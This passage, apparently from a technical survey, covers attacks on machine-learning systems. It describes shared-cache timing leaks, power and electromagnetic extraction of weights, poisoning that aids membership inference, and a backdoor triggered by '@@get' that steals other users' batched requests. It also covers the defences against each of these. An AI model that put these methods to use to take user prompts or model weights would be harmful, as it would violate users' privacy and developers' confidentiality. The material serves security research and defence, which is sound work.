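The attack requires a model that keeps part of its data in main memory and writes there continuously. An unmodified production system that wrote in short bursts leaked nothing measurable, with an AUC of about 0.5 in four configurations. Requests a second or less apart were also hard to separate. The signal is strong enough only when main memory is busy, so on a quiet server the attacker has to create extra memory traffic, and others can observe the resources this uses.

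A cloud company can nearly eliminate the leak by assigning separate memory controllers to customers who don't trust each other. In one test, a neighbour delayed the reads by 336 nanoseconds when it used the same controller and by 0.3 nanoseconds when it used the other one.

Some recent models replace part of the key-value cache with a *recurrent state*, a fixed-size set of numbers that blends information from all earlier tokens. In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that private facts could still be inferred from this state after the conversation had moved on to public subjects. The state has no separate entry for each token, so a server can't erase a fact by deleting its entry. A provider therefore has to isolate the recurrent state as well as the cache. Their attack on a shared GPU measured power rather than time, and the attacker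 needed permission to add requests to the victim's session.

### What the attacker changes and what logs could show

An attacker who times a cache counts as a querying attacker, because the guesses change the cache only in the way ordinary requests do. But in the attack by Song, Pang and colleagues, some requests serve only to empty the cache. This makes other customers wait longer, so it comes close to manipulating the hardware.

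The attacker on another GPU is closer to a passive observer. It sends the victim nothing, and in one test the victim's model ran at the same speed whether or not the attacker was measuring. An attacker that adds memory traffic to strengthen the signal is no longer close to passive.

A single request that checks for a known text looks like any other customer's request in the provider's logs. Recovering an unknown text is more distinctive because it takes many requests that share an opening but continue differently, often with the answer limited to one token. Yan and Zhang (2026) argue in *Mirage* that an attacker can't avoid this pattern, because each request reveals only a little about a secret with many possible values.

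Spreading guesses over many accounts, as distillation campaigns do, doesn't help an attacker if the provider counts continuations per opening rather than per account. A popular public template also has many continuations because each user fills it in differently, so the provider has to know which openings are public to avoid mistaking ordinary traffic for an attack.

A victim's request logs contain nothing about a neighbour on another GPU. The server's owner might notice a program that reads main memory all day, though legitimate programs do that too.

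### Defences and the speed they cost

The strongest defence against cache timing is a separate cache for each customer, which prevents anyone from getting a measurably faster response by matching another customer's text. Gu and colleagues expected this to preserve much of the benefit of caching, because different users rarely send prompts with long identical openings. Chu and colleagues found that the benefit preserved depends on the traffic. In three collections of prompts, the rate of reuse between users was 9%, 25% and 63%. Separate caches increased the time to the first token by 2–9% for a model with 13 billion weights and by 8–39% for one with 70 billion.

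Other defences try to keep some of the sharing:

| Defence | Protection | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate caches | No hits between customers | First token up to 39% later in tests by Chu and colleagues, about 45% later in one by Yan and Zhang |
| Selective sharing | No hits on text that a classifier considers private | First token up to 41% sooner than with separate caches |
| Mirage | Little to learn after the first few guesses | Up to 1.6 times the throughput of separate caches; delays only for openings under suspicion |
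| KVGov, public opening shared | No hits on private text, if the boundary is correct | Keeps an estimated 93% of the time that sharing saves |

The selective system, SafeKV, keeps new text private until a classifier has approved it for sharing. If the classifier misses a secret, other customers can detect it, at least until a second check flags suspicious reuse. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) detects suspicious reuse between users without classifying content, and isolates only the affected openings.

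Mirage keeps the shared cache but hides which requests hit it. Once a sensitive opening has been followed by too many different continuations, the system delays its answers to take as long as they would with an empty cache, and the GPU works on other requests during the delay. In tests on three models, three known attacks did little better than guessing against this defense. Mirage deliberately leaves the first few guesses unprotected, so it would probably not stop someone who needs only one request to check for a particular account number.

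Servers normally look up cached text by its *hash*, a short code computed from the tokens. Addagada's system, KVGov, adds a secret value for each customer to this calculation, so identical text has a different hash for each customer. If the secret applies to the whole prompt, each customer effectively has a separate cache. Customers can still share cached public instructions if it applies only from the point where private text begins. The estimate of 93% assumes that 2,000 of 2,119 tokens are public, and it falls to 63% if only 1,500 are. Addagada tested the protection only in simulation.

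Sun and colleagues also recommend dividing prompts at this point. In their model of coding-agent traffic, this division raised costs by 1.7–2.5%, whereas complete separation made the service two to three times as expensive. A relay can't fully enforce the division by itself, because none of the providers they studied offers customers a guaranteed way to separate the cache within one account. Anthropic allows up to 100 workspaces per organisation, so a relay with more than 100 customers has to put some of them in the same workspace.

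Defences that only change the timing, such as Mirage's delays, do not stop an attacker from reading cache hits from the reported token counts, as Sun and colleagues did. A provider that relied on delays would also have to hide those counts and any discount for cached tokens.

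## Measuring power use and electromagnetic emissions

An attacker who can get close to a chip can record the power it draws, or the electromagnetic field around it, while it runs a model. These recordings can reveal the model's architecture and sometimes its weights or the user's input. Researchers have recovered the architectures of large image models almost perfectly. They have recovered weights only from very small models and from the first layers of larger ones.

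### Why changing a bit uses power

A chip represents each bit as a high or low voltage on a wire. Raising the voltage means moving electric charge onto the wire, which takes energy from the power supply. A wire that keeps its voltage uses very little. If N wires go from low to high during one tick of the chip's clock, the chip draws roughly

E = N · C · V²

where V is the supply voltage and C is the capacitance of a wire, the amount of charge needed to raise it by one volt. N depends on the numbers the chip is processing, so the power use does too.

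To measure power, an attacker can put a small resistor in the chip's supply line and record the voltage across it, which captures the activity of the whole chip. Moving charge also creates a changing magnetic field, which an attacker can measure with a small coil, or *probe*, near the chip. The probe can sit over one part of the chip and pick up less from the rest. With either method, a recording of one run is called a *trace*.

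### Reading the layers from a trace

In *simple power analysis*, the attacker reads information directly off one or a few traces. The method comes from attacks on ciphers. *CSI Neural Network* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of the cipher RSA. A simple RSA program squares a number for every bit of the secret key and does an extra multiplication only when the bit is 1. Squaring and multiplying look different in a trace, so the attacker can read off the key.

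Different types of neural network layer also look different in these measurements, because each fetches and multiplies numbers in its own pattern. According to the survey *SoK: Neural Network Extraction Through Physical Side Channels* (Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, 2024), an attacker can often count the layers by eye if the processor is simple, and estimate the number of neurons in a layer from how long the layer takes to run. This is often impossible on chips that do many calculations at once.

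An attacker can tell two layers apart from their traces even when both require the same amount of work. A *convolutional* layer slides a small grid of weights, called a *kernel*, across an image. On an image of 28 by 28 pixels, a kernel three pixels high and four wide fits in 26 × 25 = 650 positions. A kernel four high and three wide also fits in 650, so both layers need 650 × 12 = 7,800 multiplications. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues recorded both on a commercial accelerator and found that the traces differed. Most earlier attacks assumed square kernels, so they would have misidentified the shape of both.

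*TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) describes the most complete attack of this type. It targets Google's Edge TPU, a chip that runs models in small devices and whose internal design is secret. The researchers removed the cooling fan and heat sink, scanned the chip's surface in a 10-by-10 grid, and placed a probe where the signal at the chip's operating frequency was strongest. They then worked through the model one layer at a time, comparing the recorded trace with traces of candidate layers made on the same equipment. Earlier attacks trained a classifier on known architectures and failed on unfamiliar ones. This attack recovered the layer settings with 99.91% accuracy, including those of well-known image models such as ResNet-50.

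*TPUXtract* lets an attacker learn which calculations the chip performs and in what order. It does not recover the weights, but this information is the starting point for recovering them.

### Testing guesses about a weight

One trace is usually too noisy to show a weight directly. *Correlation power analysis* combines many traces by testing guesses. The chip computes a neuron's sum one product at a time:

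z(i+1) = w(i) · x(i) + z(i), with z(0) = 0

where w(i) is a secret weight, x(i) is the input it multiplies, and z(i) is the running total. If the attacker knows the inputs and has already recovered the earlier weights, only w(i) is unknown. The attacker tries every plausible value, calculates the total that each would produce, and predicts the signal from that total with a *leakage model*. Two models are common:

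- *Hamming weight* is the number of bits set to 1 in the new total, HW(z(i+1)).
- *Hamming distance* is the number of bits that flip when the new total replaces the old one, HW(z(i) ⊕ z(i+1)), where ⊕ marks the bits in which two numbers differ.

When 8 (1000 in binary) replaces 7 (0111), the new value's Hamming weight is 1, but the Hamming distance between the two values is 4. The distance usually describes the power use of a *register* better, since a register is a storage cell that the chip keeps overwriting.

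A small example shows how the test works. The secret weight is 3, the total starts at zero, and the inputs are 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7. The products are 3, 6, 9, 15 and 21, which in binary are 11, 110, 1001, 1111 and 10101. If the signal follows the Hamming weight and there is no noise, the five measurements are proportional to 2, 2, 2, 4 and 3. The attacker compares these measurements t with the predictions p for each guess, using the correlation

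ρ = Σ(p − p̄)(t − t̄) / √( Σ(p − p̄)² · Σ(t − t̄)² )

where the bars mark averages.

| Guess | Predicted bit counts | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 2, 2, 2, 4, 3 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2, 2, 4, 3, 3 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 2, 2, 2, 4, 3 | 1.00 |

Correlation doesn't depend on scale or offset, so the attacker doesn't need to know how many volts one bit produces. But a guess of 6 ties with the correct answer, 3. Doubling a binary number only adds a zero at the end, so 3x and 6x always have the same number of 1s, and more inputs would not break the tie.

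A later step in the sum can rule out guess 6. If the register already contains 1, the true totals are 4, 7, 10, 16 and 22, with bit counts of 1, 3, 2, 1 and 3. Under guess 6, the bit counts would be 3, 3, 3, 5 and 4, which don't match.

The running total also makes the search feasible, because the attacker can recover one weight at a time. A kernel with nine 16-bit weights has 2¹⁴⁴ possible combinations, but this approach takes at most 9 × 65,536, or about 590,000, guesses.

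### Weights from microcontrollers

Batina and colleagues introduced this kind of attack on neural networks. They targeted two microcontrollers, the small processors found in appliances and sensors, and recovered the number of layers and neurons, the functions applied to each neuron's sum, and the weights to a precision of about 0.01. According to *BlackJack* (2023), which describes a defence, the copied networks lost less than one percentage point of accuracy compared with the originals. Batina and colleagues report success on both an 8-bit and a 32-bit chip, but Kurian and colleagues list the weight recovery on the 32-bit chip as unsuccessful.

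A precision of 0.01 leaves most of a 32-bit weight unknown. *Guess My Weight* (Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues, 2026) recovered one such weight exactly by *profiling*, or first studying a device that the attacker controls. The researchers recorded 50,000 traces of a small network on a microcontroller, changing all its weights at random after every 100 traces. They learned the typical signal for each possible bit count at five moments in the calculation. They then fixed the weights and recorded new traces. They scored each guess at the weight by adding up how well its predicted bit counts explained the new signals.

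The attack succeeded 99% of the time with 171 traces, and every time with 263 or more. It needed many traces because the noise was two to three times as large as the difference in signal between neighbouring bit counts. The strongest wrong guesses were the true weight, 1.43, divided by 2, 4, 16 or 256. These collide with the true weight for the same reason that 3 collides with 6.

This was one of 67 weights, and the easiest to attack, because the chip uses it first and the attacker chooses the number it multiplies. Fillo and colleagues also used the same circuit board for profiling and for the attack. A second board of the same model would differ slightly, so the learned signals might be less accurate for it.

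### Many calculations at once

Larger chips multiply many weights at the same time, and a measurement of total power combines the signals from all these multiplications. If n multiplier units produce independent signals of equal strength, the power predicted from a correct guess of one unit's weight has a correlation of only 1/√n with the total, which is 0.25 for 16 units.

The units of an AI accelerator often multiply the same input by different weights, so they are not independent. Brosch, Probst and colleagues (2026) showed in *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* that, as a result, a wrong guess can match the combined signal better than any correct one. In noise-free simulations, the attack failed with about 15 units working in parallel. On a real chip, it failed with about eight, even though the chip ran at only 1 MHz to make the measurements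 cleaner. An attacker therefore needs a probe that picks up just a few units.

Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (*BarraCUDA*, 2023) used such a probe on two of NVIDIA's Jetson boards, small computers with graphics processors, used in cameras, robots and drones. They removed the heat sinks and placed the probe between capacitors, which smooth the power supply. To find where and when to measure, they recorded two sets of traces on a board they controlled, one with a weight held fixed and one with that weight varied at random. The weight leaks wherever the two sets differ by more than chance would explain.

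On the older board, collecting the traces took ten days. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey, reports about 15 million traces. Horvath and colleagues found that 20 million were enough to extract every weight they tried. They extracted weights from the first two convolutional layers of EfficientNet, a widely used image model. Each 16-bit weight then took about six minutes to compute. At that rate, a network of 550,000 weights would take more than six years on one processor or about three weeks on 100.

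*BarraCUDA* attacked a graphics processor's general-purpose units, but newer models mostly run on Tensor Cores, units built to multiply tables of numbers. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) extracted all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network running on Tensor Cores, using at most a few hundred thousand traces per weight.

*Kraken* needed fewer traces because its leakage model includes more of what the chip does. A graphics processor runs threads in groups of 32. *BarraCUDA* predicted the signal of a single thread, while *Kraken* predicts that of the whole group. In the network it attacked, one Tensor Core instruction multiplies the same weight by 16 different inputs, so the leakage model adds up the predicted bit flips for all 16 results. A kernel also reuses the weight later, at other positions in the image. By combining three such moments, *Kraken* recovered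 one weight from about 10,000 traces.

### An antenna a metre away

The same researchers placed an antenna 100 cm from an RTX 4090, a powerful consumer graphics card, with a sheet of glass in between. The card was running Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model. The number of tokens the model generated was clearly visible in the card's radiation, since each token requires one pass through the model.

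The researchers then tried to find three weights from the model's first layer. They recorded 2 million traces by running 4,000 different inputs 500 times each. Averaging 500 repetitions reduces random noise by a factor of about 22. Out of 5,106 candidates, the correct value ranked first for one weight, fifth for another and twelfth for the third. Chance would very rarely produce such rankings, so the signal carries information about the weights at that distance.

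This test assumed that the attacker already knew the seven weights that the chip combines with each target. Without them, the attacker would also have to guess a 32-bit sum, bringing the search to about 22 trillion combinations per weight. The search also requires changing one input while holding the others fixed. A language model turns each token into a fixed list of numbers, so a user cannot change just one of them. Horvath and colleagues call exploiting the leak "not yet practical".

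Many developers adapt a public model with a method called LoRA, which trains only a small set of weights. An attacker could copy the adapted model by downloading the public one and extracting only that small set.

| Attack | Target | Position of the sensor | What it recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSI NN | Two microcontrollers | At the chip | Architecture and approximate weights of small networks |
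| BarraCUDA | NVIDIA Jetson boards | Beside the chip, heat sink removed | Weights from the first two layers |
| TPUXtract | Google Edge TPU | Over the chip, fan and heat sink removed | Layer settings, no weights |
| Kraken, near | Tensor Cores of a Jetson board | Over the chip | All 288 weights of one layer |
| Kraken, far | RTX 4090 graphics card | 100 cm away, through glass | One weight, and short lists for two more, with seven others known |
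| Guess My Weight | A microcontroller | Power supply | One 32-bit weight, exactly |

### Why a model is harder to recover than a key

None of these attacks recovered every layer of a large trained model. The obvious explanation is noise, which better equipment could reduce. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* by simulating an attack without noise. The attacker sees the exact Hamming weight or Hamming distance of every running total and knows the architecture and the inputs. The attacker recovers the weights in order, using each one to calculate the next total, so a mistake can affect later guesses.

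With perfect measurements like these, an attacker needs fewer than ten traces to recover the whole key of AES, the standard cipher for encrypting data. For a trained eight-layer image classifier, 150,000 traces were not enough to recover every weight exactly. An attacker who only wants a copy as accurate as the original needs fewer traces.

| Target | Layers | Weights | Noise-free traces for an equally accurate copy |
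|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 8 | 550,000 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | More than 200,000 |

VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have almost the same number of weights, so depth seems to matter much more than size. The attack on ResNet-18 used 200,000 traces and over $5,000 of computing, and it still failed in the second-to-last layer. ResNet-18 is an old and fairly small model. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 layers, each more complex than a layer of ResNet-18.

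Qaiss and colleagues identify two causes. The first is rounding. Models usually store numbers in a *floating-point* format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so the numbers it can store are further apart when they are large. In the common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers between 8 and 16 differ by 1/128, or about 0.008.

Suppose the running total is 8, the input is 0.5, and the attacker wants to know whether the weight is 0.5 or the next possible value, 0.50049. The products are 0.25 and 0.25024. Adding either to 8 gives 8.25 after rounding, so the attacker would predict the same signal for both weights and has to wait for an input that gives different totals. Such inputs become rarer as more products are added, because the total tends to grow. About a quarter of inputs fail to distinguish neighbouring guesses for the first weight in a kernel, about half fail for the second,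 and the share approaches 100% for weights late in a long sum.

A cipher doesn't have this problem. Its designers want a change in one bit of the key to alter many bits of the result, so even a nearly correct guess leads to clearly wrong predictions.

The second cause is that data becomes less varied as it moves through a model. A classifier has to give thousands of different cat pictures the same answer, so it discards the differences between them layer by layer. Many networks also apply *ReLU*, a function that replaces every negative sum with zero. If the input to a weight is always zero, the weight never affects the total and no number of traces can reveal it.

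Test data matters for the same reason. Random pixels, which earlier attacks commonly used, produce less variety in the deeper layers than photographs do, and Qaiss and colleagues made far fewer errors with photographs. They also show that networks with random weights, a common target in earlier work, do not represent trained networks well. In two such random networks, every recovered weight was wrong from the fourth or fifth layer onwards, because the numbers inside the network had grown too large for the format or shrunk towards zero.

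### Why an approximate copy is easier

Rounding also helps the attacker, because it hides small mistakes. If two neighbouring values of a weight usually produce the same total, a model with the wrong one usually gives the same answer. When Qaiss and colleagues changed one weight by the smallest possible amount, the error disappeared from over 80% of the totals within a few steps. ReLU removes other errors by turning both the right and the wrong sum into zero. The attacker can use any value for a weight that never affects the total.

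With 5,000 noise-free traces, the copy of the eight-layer network matched the original's accuracy of about 84%. The copy also worked as well as the original for designing altered images that fool the original. The attacker had to fix one kind of large error, in which every weight in a group has the wrong sign. This error arises because reversing all the signs hardly changes the pattern of bit counts when the group's inputs are all positive or zero. In the last layer, the error makes the model consistently fail on one class, such as ships, so the attacker can find and correct it with a few labelled pictures.

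Horváth, Lauret and colleagues had been more pessimistic about imperfect copies. They added random errors to the weights of MobileNet, a compact image model, and found that the weights had to correlate with the originals at more than 0.9994 to keep its accuracy above 78%. The two results are compatible because random noise changes every weight regardless of its effect on the output, whereas correlation analysis tends to confuse weights whose effects are nearly the same.

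An incomplete copy can also be useful. The attacker can tell where the recovery fails because the best guess no longer stands out from the other guesses. They can keep the layers before that point and train new ones after it. Qaiss and colleagues needed less training data to match the original model when they had recovered more of its layers.

### What realistic noise adds

To estimate how noisy real measurements are, Qaiss and colleagues added random noise to their simulation until the results matched those of *BarraCUDA*. The noise they needed had a standard deviation of 850 bits. The number of 1s in a random 16-bit number has a standard deviation of 2, so the noise is about 425 times as large as the signal, and the correlation between the correct guess and the measurements is about 1/425.

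Wrong guesses also correlate slightly by chance, typically by about 1/√N after N traces. For the correct guess to stand out at five times that level, the attacker needs roughly

N = (5 × 425)² ≈ 4.5 million traces

even if no guesses collide.

The simulation used 12.24 million traces. Under what Qaiss and colleagues took to be the conditions of *BarraCUDA*, with random weights and the correct earlier values supplied for each new guess, the attack found 86% of the weights in the first layer and 76% in the second. On a trained version of the same model, where the attacker had to rely on its own earlier guesses, the attack found only 34% in the first layer and under 2% in the second.

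These results apply to the particular attack that Qaiss and colleagues simulated. For each weight, it uses the signal from only one position of the kernel, whereas *Kraken* combined several and needed far fewer traces than *BarraCUDA*. Models that use whole numbers, like the one *Kraken* attacked, may also be easier to attack because they avoid floating-point rounding, and Qaiss and colleagues did not test them. But collecting more traces or reducing the noise would not be enough by itself, since the simulated attack on ResNet-18 failed even without noise.

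### Known inputs and the word "passive"

Researchers usually describe side-channel attackers as passive, and Batina and colleagues also call theirs an eavesdropper. But correlation power analysis works only if the attacker knows the inputs, because every prediction starts from them. Some attacks also require the attacker to choose them:

- CSI NN and the 16-bit version of *BarraCUDA* work with any varied inputs that the attacker knows.
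- The 8-bit version of *BarraCUDA* uses chosen inputs to reduce the number of combinations to test.
- The *Kraken* attack on Tensor Cores sets three of every four inputs to zero, so that the result depends on only one weight.
- The attacker in *Guess My Weight* chooses the inputs and can load any weights onto a similar device.
- *TPUXtract* needs inputs of the right size, and the attacker also has to run other models on the chip.

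Brosch and colleagues follow the usual convention, in which a passive attacker may choose the inputs but may not tamper with the device, so fault injection is excluded. But an attacker who supplies inputs is querying the model as well as recording a side channel. A purely passive observer could recover weights only by learning the inputs some other way, for example by watching the same scene as a smart camera. This observer would be like a known-plaintext attacker on a cipher.

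An observer who doesn't know the inputs can use simple power analysis to read parts of the architecture. An observer can also try to recover the inputs themselves. Batina and colleagues did this for a network they already knew, using a single measurement for each input. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues correctly identified 88.6% of the handwritten digits an accelerator was processing, using a classifier trained on labelled traces and no knowledge of the network's architecture or weights. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues describe an electromagnetic attack that recovers inputs from Google's Edge TPU, and point out that such devices often process faces or medical images.

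### Masking, shuffling and shielding

*Masking* splits each secret value into random parts, so that no single part depends on the secret. To mask one bit b, the chip picks a random bit r and works with r and b ⊕ r. If b is 0, the two parts are equal, so together they contain either zero or two 1s. If b is 1, the parts differ, so they contain exactly one. The average number of 1s is one in both cases, so an attacker can't recover b with ordinary correlation analysis.

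But the spread around the average is different, and an attacker can detect it by squaring the signal before looking for correlations. This is called a *higher-order* attack. Squaring also amplifies the noise, so the attacker needs many more traces. *Kraken* used this technique to combine an unmasked chip's signals from several moments.

*Shuffling* performs the multiplications in a random order. With 16 possible positions, the targeted multiplication happens at the expected moment in only one trace out of 16. The correlation falls by a factor of about 16, and the attacker needs about 16² = 256 times as many traces. Adding up the signal from all 16 positions can reduce this to about 16 times as many. *BlackJack* builds shuffling into the hardware. In its tests, the CSI NN attack produced a much less accurate copy of a shuffled network than of an unprotected one.

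Both defences make the attack harder but not impossible, and Horváth, Lauret and colleagues note that the defences reduce speed and take up more chip area. Researchers have tested masking mainly on networks with single-bit weights, which are the simplest to mask.

*Shielding* encloses the device in metal. According to Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, it would protect against a distant antenna without the need for masking or shuffling. It does little against an attacker who has the device and can open the case. NVIDIA responded to *BarraCUDA* by advising customers to prevent physical access, which is reasonable for a data centre but not for a manufacturer that sells cameras to the public.

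### Whether anyone would notice

A probe doesn't change the model's answers or the device's request log, but preparing the device is easier to notice. A graphics card without its heat sink can overheat and shut down, which Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues warn could reveal the attack. An antenna requires no changes to the card, but somebody might see it because it must stay within about a metre while the attacker collects millions of traces.

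The inputs can also leave evidence. In the antenna experiment, each of 4,000 inputs ran 500 times. Such repetition would stand out in a hosted model's request log. An attacker who could tolerate noisier measurements might use ordinary, varied requests instead.

An attack on a Jetson board or the Edge TPU may go unnoticed, because the attacker can buy the product, open it at home and run it for ten days while the company that owns the model receives no records. A manufacturer could add a switch that erases the weights when someone opens the case, but it would have to work without anyone watching. Detection is more realistic when the device belongs to someone other than the attacker. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues give the example of a hospital employee who attaches a probe to a portable ultrasound machine, where a coworker could find it.

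## Whether passive attackers seek only secrets and intellectual property

Passive attacks target confidentiality almost by definition, but the common claim that they mainly target intellectual property depends on what attackers want and can get. That claim is doubtful, because someone who eavesdrops on a chatbot mostly learns about its users.

### The argument from definitions

The reasoning behind the first part is short:

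1. A passive attack changes nothing in the system.
2. Nobody can violate integrity or availability without changing something in the system.
3. A passive attack can therefore violate only confidentiality.

The argument is valid as long as "the system" means the same thing throughout. *SoK: Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) points out that an attacker can make a finished model give wrong answers without tampering with it, so the second premise is false if "the system" means only the model. The term must also cover the inputs, the training data and the hardware.

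On that reading, the conclusion is true of passive observers by definition, but the definition isn't evidence of what attackers want. Someone who only observes a system can't alter it, but they may plan to alter it later.

For querying attackers, the first premise is false on a strict reading, because every request takes up processor time. How much this matters depends on how busy the service is. In the simplest textbook model of a queue for one server, the average time from request to answer is

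s / (1 − u)

where s is the average processing time and u is the share of the time that the server is busy. Suppose s is 2 seconds and an attacker's queries add 0.05 to u. On a half-busy server, the average time rises from 4 seconds to 4.4. On a server that is already busy 90% of the time, it doubles from 20 seconds to 40. A large provider can add servers or limit accounts, so the attacker may cost it money without delaying anybody. Still, an attacker who wants only information can harm availability as a side effect, as cache-timing attackers do when they push other customers' text out of the cache.

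### Secrets sorted by owner

The secrets an attacker can learn belong to the developer, the users or third parties. The developer's secrets include the *system prompt*, a chatbot's hidden instructions.

| Owner | Secrets | Passive observer | Querying attacker | Manipulating attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights, architecture, system prompt | Parts of the architecture, from power use or radiation | Weights of simple models; a distilled copy; parts of a system prompt, from cache timing | System prompt, through requests that trick the model |
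| Users | Prompts and answers | Topics and some text, from packet sizes and timing | Prompts that the attacker can guess, from a shared cache | Prompts and answers, through a backdoor that mixes up users' requests |
| Third parties | Training records | Little, unless the observer can read gradients | Whether a record was in the training data | The same, more reliably, through poisoned data |

Recording a chatbot's encrypted traffic requires the least access of these attacks, and it exposes users rather than the developer. Power measurements can reveal weights, but usually only to someone who also sends the inputs. The distillation campaigns clearly target intellectual property, but their operators aren't passive observers.

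Providers can find distillation campaigns in their logs, but not eavesdropping. A count of published cases would therefore overstate how common model copying is relative to spying on users, by an unknown amount.

Training data can also be intellectual property, but it often belongs to someone other than the developer. *Verbatim Recall in LLMs*, an article by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, describes an experiment with 81 copyrighted books. Researchers fine-tuned three language models to expand plot summaries into full passages. The models then reproduced up to 85–90% of books not used in the fine-tuning, including single passages of more than 460 words. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on Haruki Murakami's novels alone made it reproduce text by dozens of other authors, which suggests that the original training had already stored that text in the weights.

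So a thief who takes a developer's weights may also take other people's work. Published books aren't secret, but the law firm warns that someone could extract a company's confidential documents the same way if they were in the training data.

### Changing a model to learn its secrets

Active attackers may also seek secrets, not just disruption. For example, participants in joint training may tamper with the shared model to find out whose records it was trained on. Attackers can also use poisoning to learn secrets, and a simple classifier shows why this works.

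A *nearest-neighbour* classifier gives a picture the most common label among the k training pictures most similar to it. Suppose k is 5 and an attacker wants to know whether a certain photograph, labelled "cat", is in the training data. The attacker adds five pictures to the training data: four copies of the photograph, two labelled "cat" and two labelled "dog", and a slightly altered copy labelled "dog". The attacker later asks the classifier to label the photograph.

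If the original was in the data, the five nearest neighbours are the original and the four copies, and "cat" wins by three votes to two. If it wasn't, the altered copy is the fifth neighbour, and "dog" wins by three to two. One query is therefore enough to tell whether the original was in the data, provided that no other training picture is as close as the altered copy.

The attacker has to make the classifier's answer depend on that single record. Adding many correctly labelled copies would not work, because the classifier would then answer "cat" whether or not the original was there.

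Neural networks don't have such clean tie-breaks, but *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) found that poisoning still helps attackers a great deal. Adding eight poisoned pictures, about 0.02% of the CIFAR-10 training set, raised the share of members that membership inference identified from 7% to 59%, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The researchers also hid a six-digit code in a language model's training text. Guessing the code blindly would typically take about 500,000 attempts. An earlier extraction attack took 9,018, and adding 64 poisoned sentences reduced this to 230.

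These attackers knew which record they were targeting, and the researchers didn't require the poisoned examples to be hard to notice. A developer who looked for identical pictures with conflicting labels would easily find the four copies in the cat example. Differential privacy also protects a record in a poisoned dataset, though it makes the model less accurate, as it usually does.

In multiparty training, poisoning is harder to rule out. A participant who supplies half the data can follow every step of the protocol and still reduce the error rate of membership inference on everyone else's records by a factor of eight. The cryptography doesn't stop a participant from choosing data that makes the finished model leak the others' data. *Truth Serum* relates this to an old principle of computer security, that privacy requires integrity.

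### Stealing from other users in the same batch

A manipulating attacker can also steal what other users send to a model. Servers often process several users' requests together, as a *batch*, to make better use of the hardware, and users expect their requests to be kept separate. Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) showed in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* that someone who can edit the model's architecture before deployment can break this separation.

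Their backdoor adds a handful of operations to the first layer of a language model. Some of these operations look for a trigger, such as a prompt that begins with "@@get". They add up part of the prompt's entry in the key-value cache and compare the sum with a stored number. If the two match, other operations move data between users' places in the batch. The attacker can use this in three ways:

- A "get" attack sends the victim's answer to the attacker without changing what the victim receives.
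- A "set" attack sends the attacker's answer to the victim.
- A "steer" attack shifts the numbers inside the model in a chosen direction. This can bias the victim's answer, or make the model repeat the victim's prompt so that the attacker can read it.

The "get" and "set" attacks always work once the trigger is active, while steering works with high probability. The same change to a model can therefore be used for theft or tampering, so an inspector who finds the backdoor can't tell from the method alone which one the attacker wanted.

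A defender has a good chance of finding it, because the architecture is a list of operations that a program can inspect. Küchler and colleagues wrote a checker that traces where each user's data can flow and proves that no request affects another. The proof assumes that the server and the software that compiles the model work correctly.

The checker also found over 200 models on the Hugging Face website that leak information between users by accident. The cause was *dynamic quantization*, which saves computing time by rounding numbers to a limited set of levels, such as 256. The spacing of the levels depends on the largest and smallest numbers in the batch. If all the numbers lie between −1.28 and 1.27, the levels are 0.01 apart. If another user's request adds a value of about 24, the levels are about 0.1 apart, so the program rounds 0.34 to about 0.3. One user's request can therefore slightly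 change another's answer.

### Copying a model in order to fool it

Stealing a model can also prepare for a later attack on integrity. The attacker can use the copy's gradients to alter a picture so that the copy misclassifies it, and then hope that the picture *transfers*, meaning that the original model misclassifies it too.

How well an attacker can use a copy of a model to fool the original depends on how closely the copy matches it. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) tested copies that computed the same function as the original apart from tiny rounding errors. Pictures designed to fool these copies also fooled the original every time.

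Copies made by training on the original's answers are less reliable. *Army of Thieves* (2023) found that when the copy had a different architecture from the original, attacks built on the copy had a low success rate against the original, even though the copy was accurate and usually agreed with it. For example, suppose a spam filter blocks every message that scores above 0.50 and its copy blocks every message above 0.60. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the filters agree on 90% of messages. But a spammer who uses the copy as a guide and lowers a message's score from 0.65 to 0.59 will get past only the copy.

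Copying may also add little to what an attacker could do without it. *Can't Steal?* (2022) describes an attack on an image encoder, a model that converts pictures into lists of numbers for other programs to use. Altered pictures designed on a stolen copy reduced the target's accuracy to 20.3%, compared with 24.6% for pictures designed on a model that was not a copy. An attacker could therefore do most of the damage without stealing the model.

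These results are hard to compare because they use different measures. The 2019 figure is the share of altered pictures that fooled the original, while the 2022 figures are the accuracy that remained. *DeepSteal* (2021), which describes an attack that leaks weights through a computer's memory, provides a useful benchmark by comparing pictures designed on the copy with those of an attacker who knows everything about the original. The review *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) warns that many papers on fooling models measure only transfer and don't test whether the copy can do the original's job.

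Duddu and colleagues list similar architecture and similar behaviour as separate factors that help an attack transfer from one model to another. An observer who learned a model's architecture from its radiation could therefore help somebody else build a better copy and use it to fool the original. The observer would violate only the model's confidentiality, but the resulting attack would harm its integrity.

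### When learning a secret is a legal wrong

US trade-secret law does not use the distinction between active and passive attackers to decide whether someone who learns a developer's secret has acted unlawfully. Under the United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), information is a trade secret if it has economic value because others don't know it and its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. This definition easily covers the weights of a closed model but normally not a user's question about a rash, which other laws may protect.

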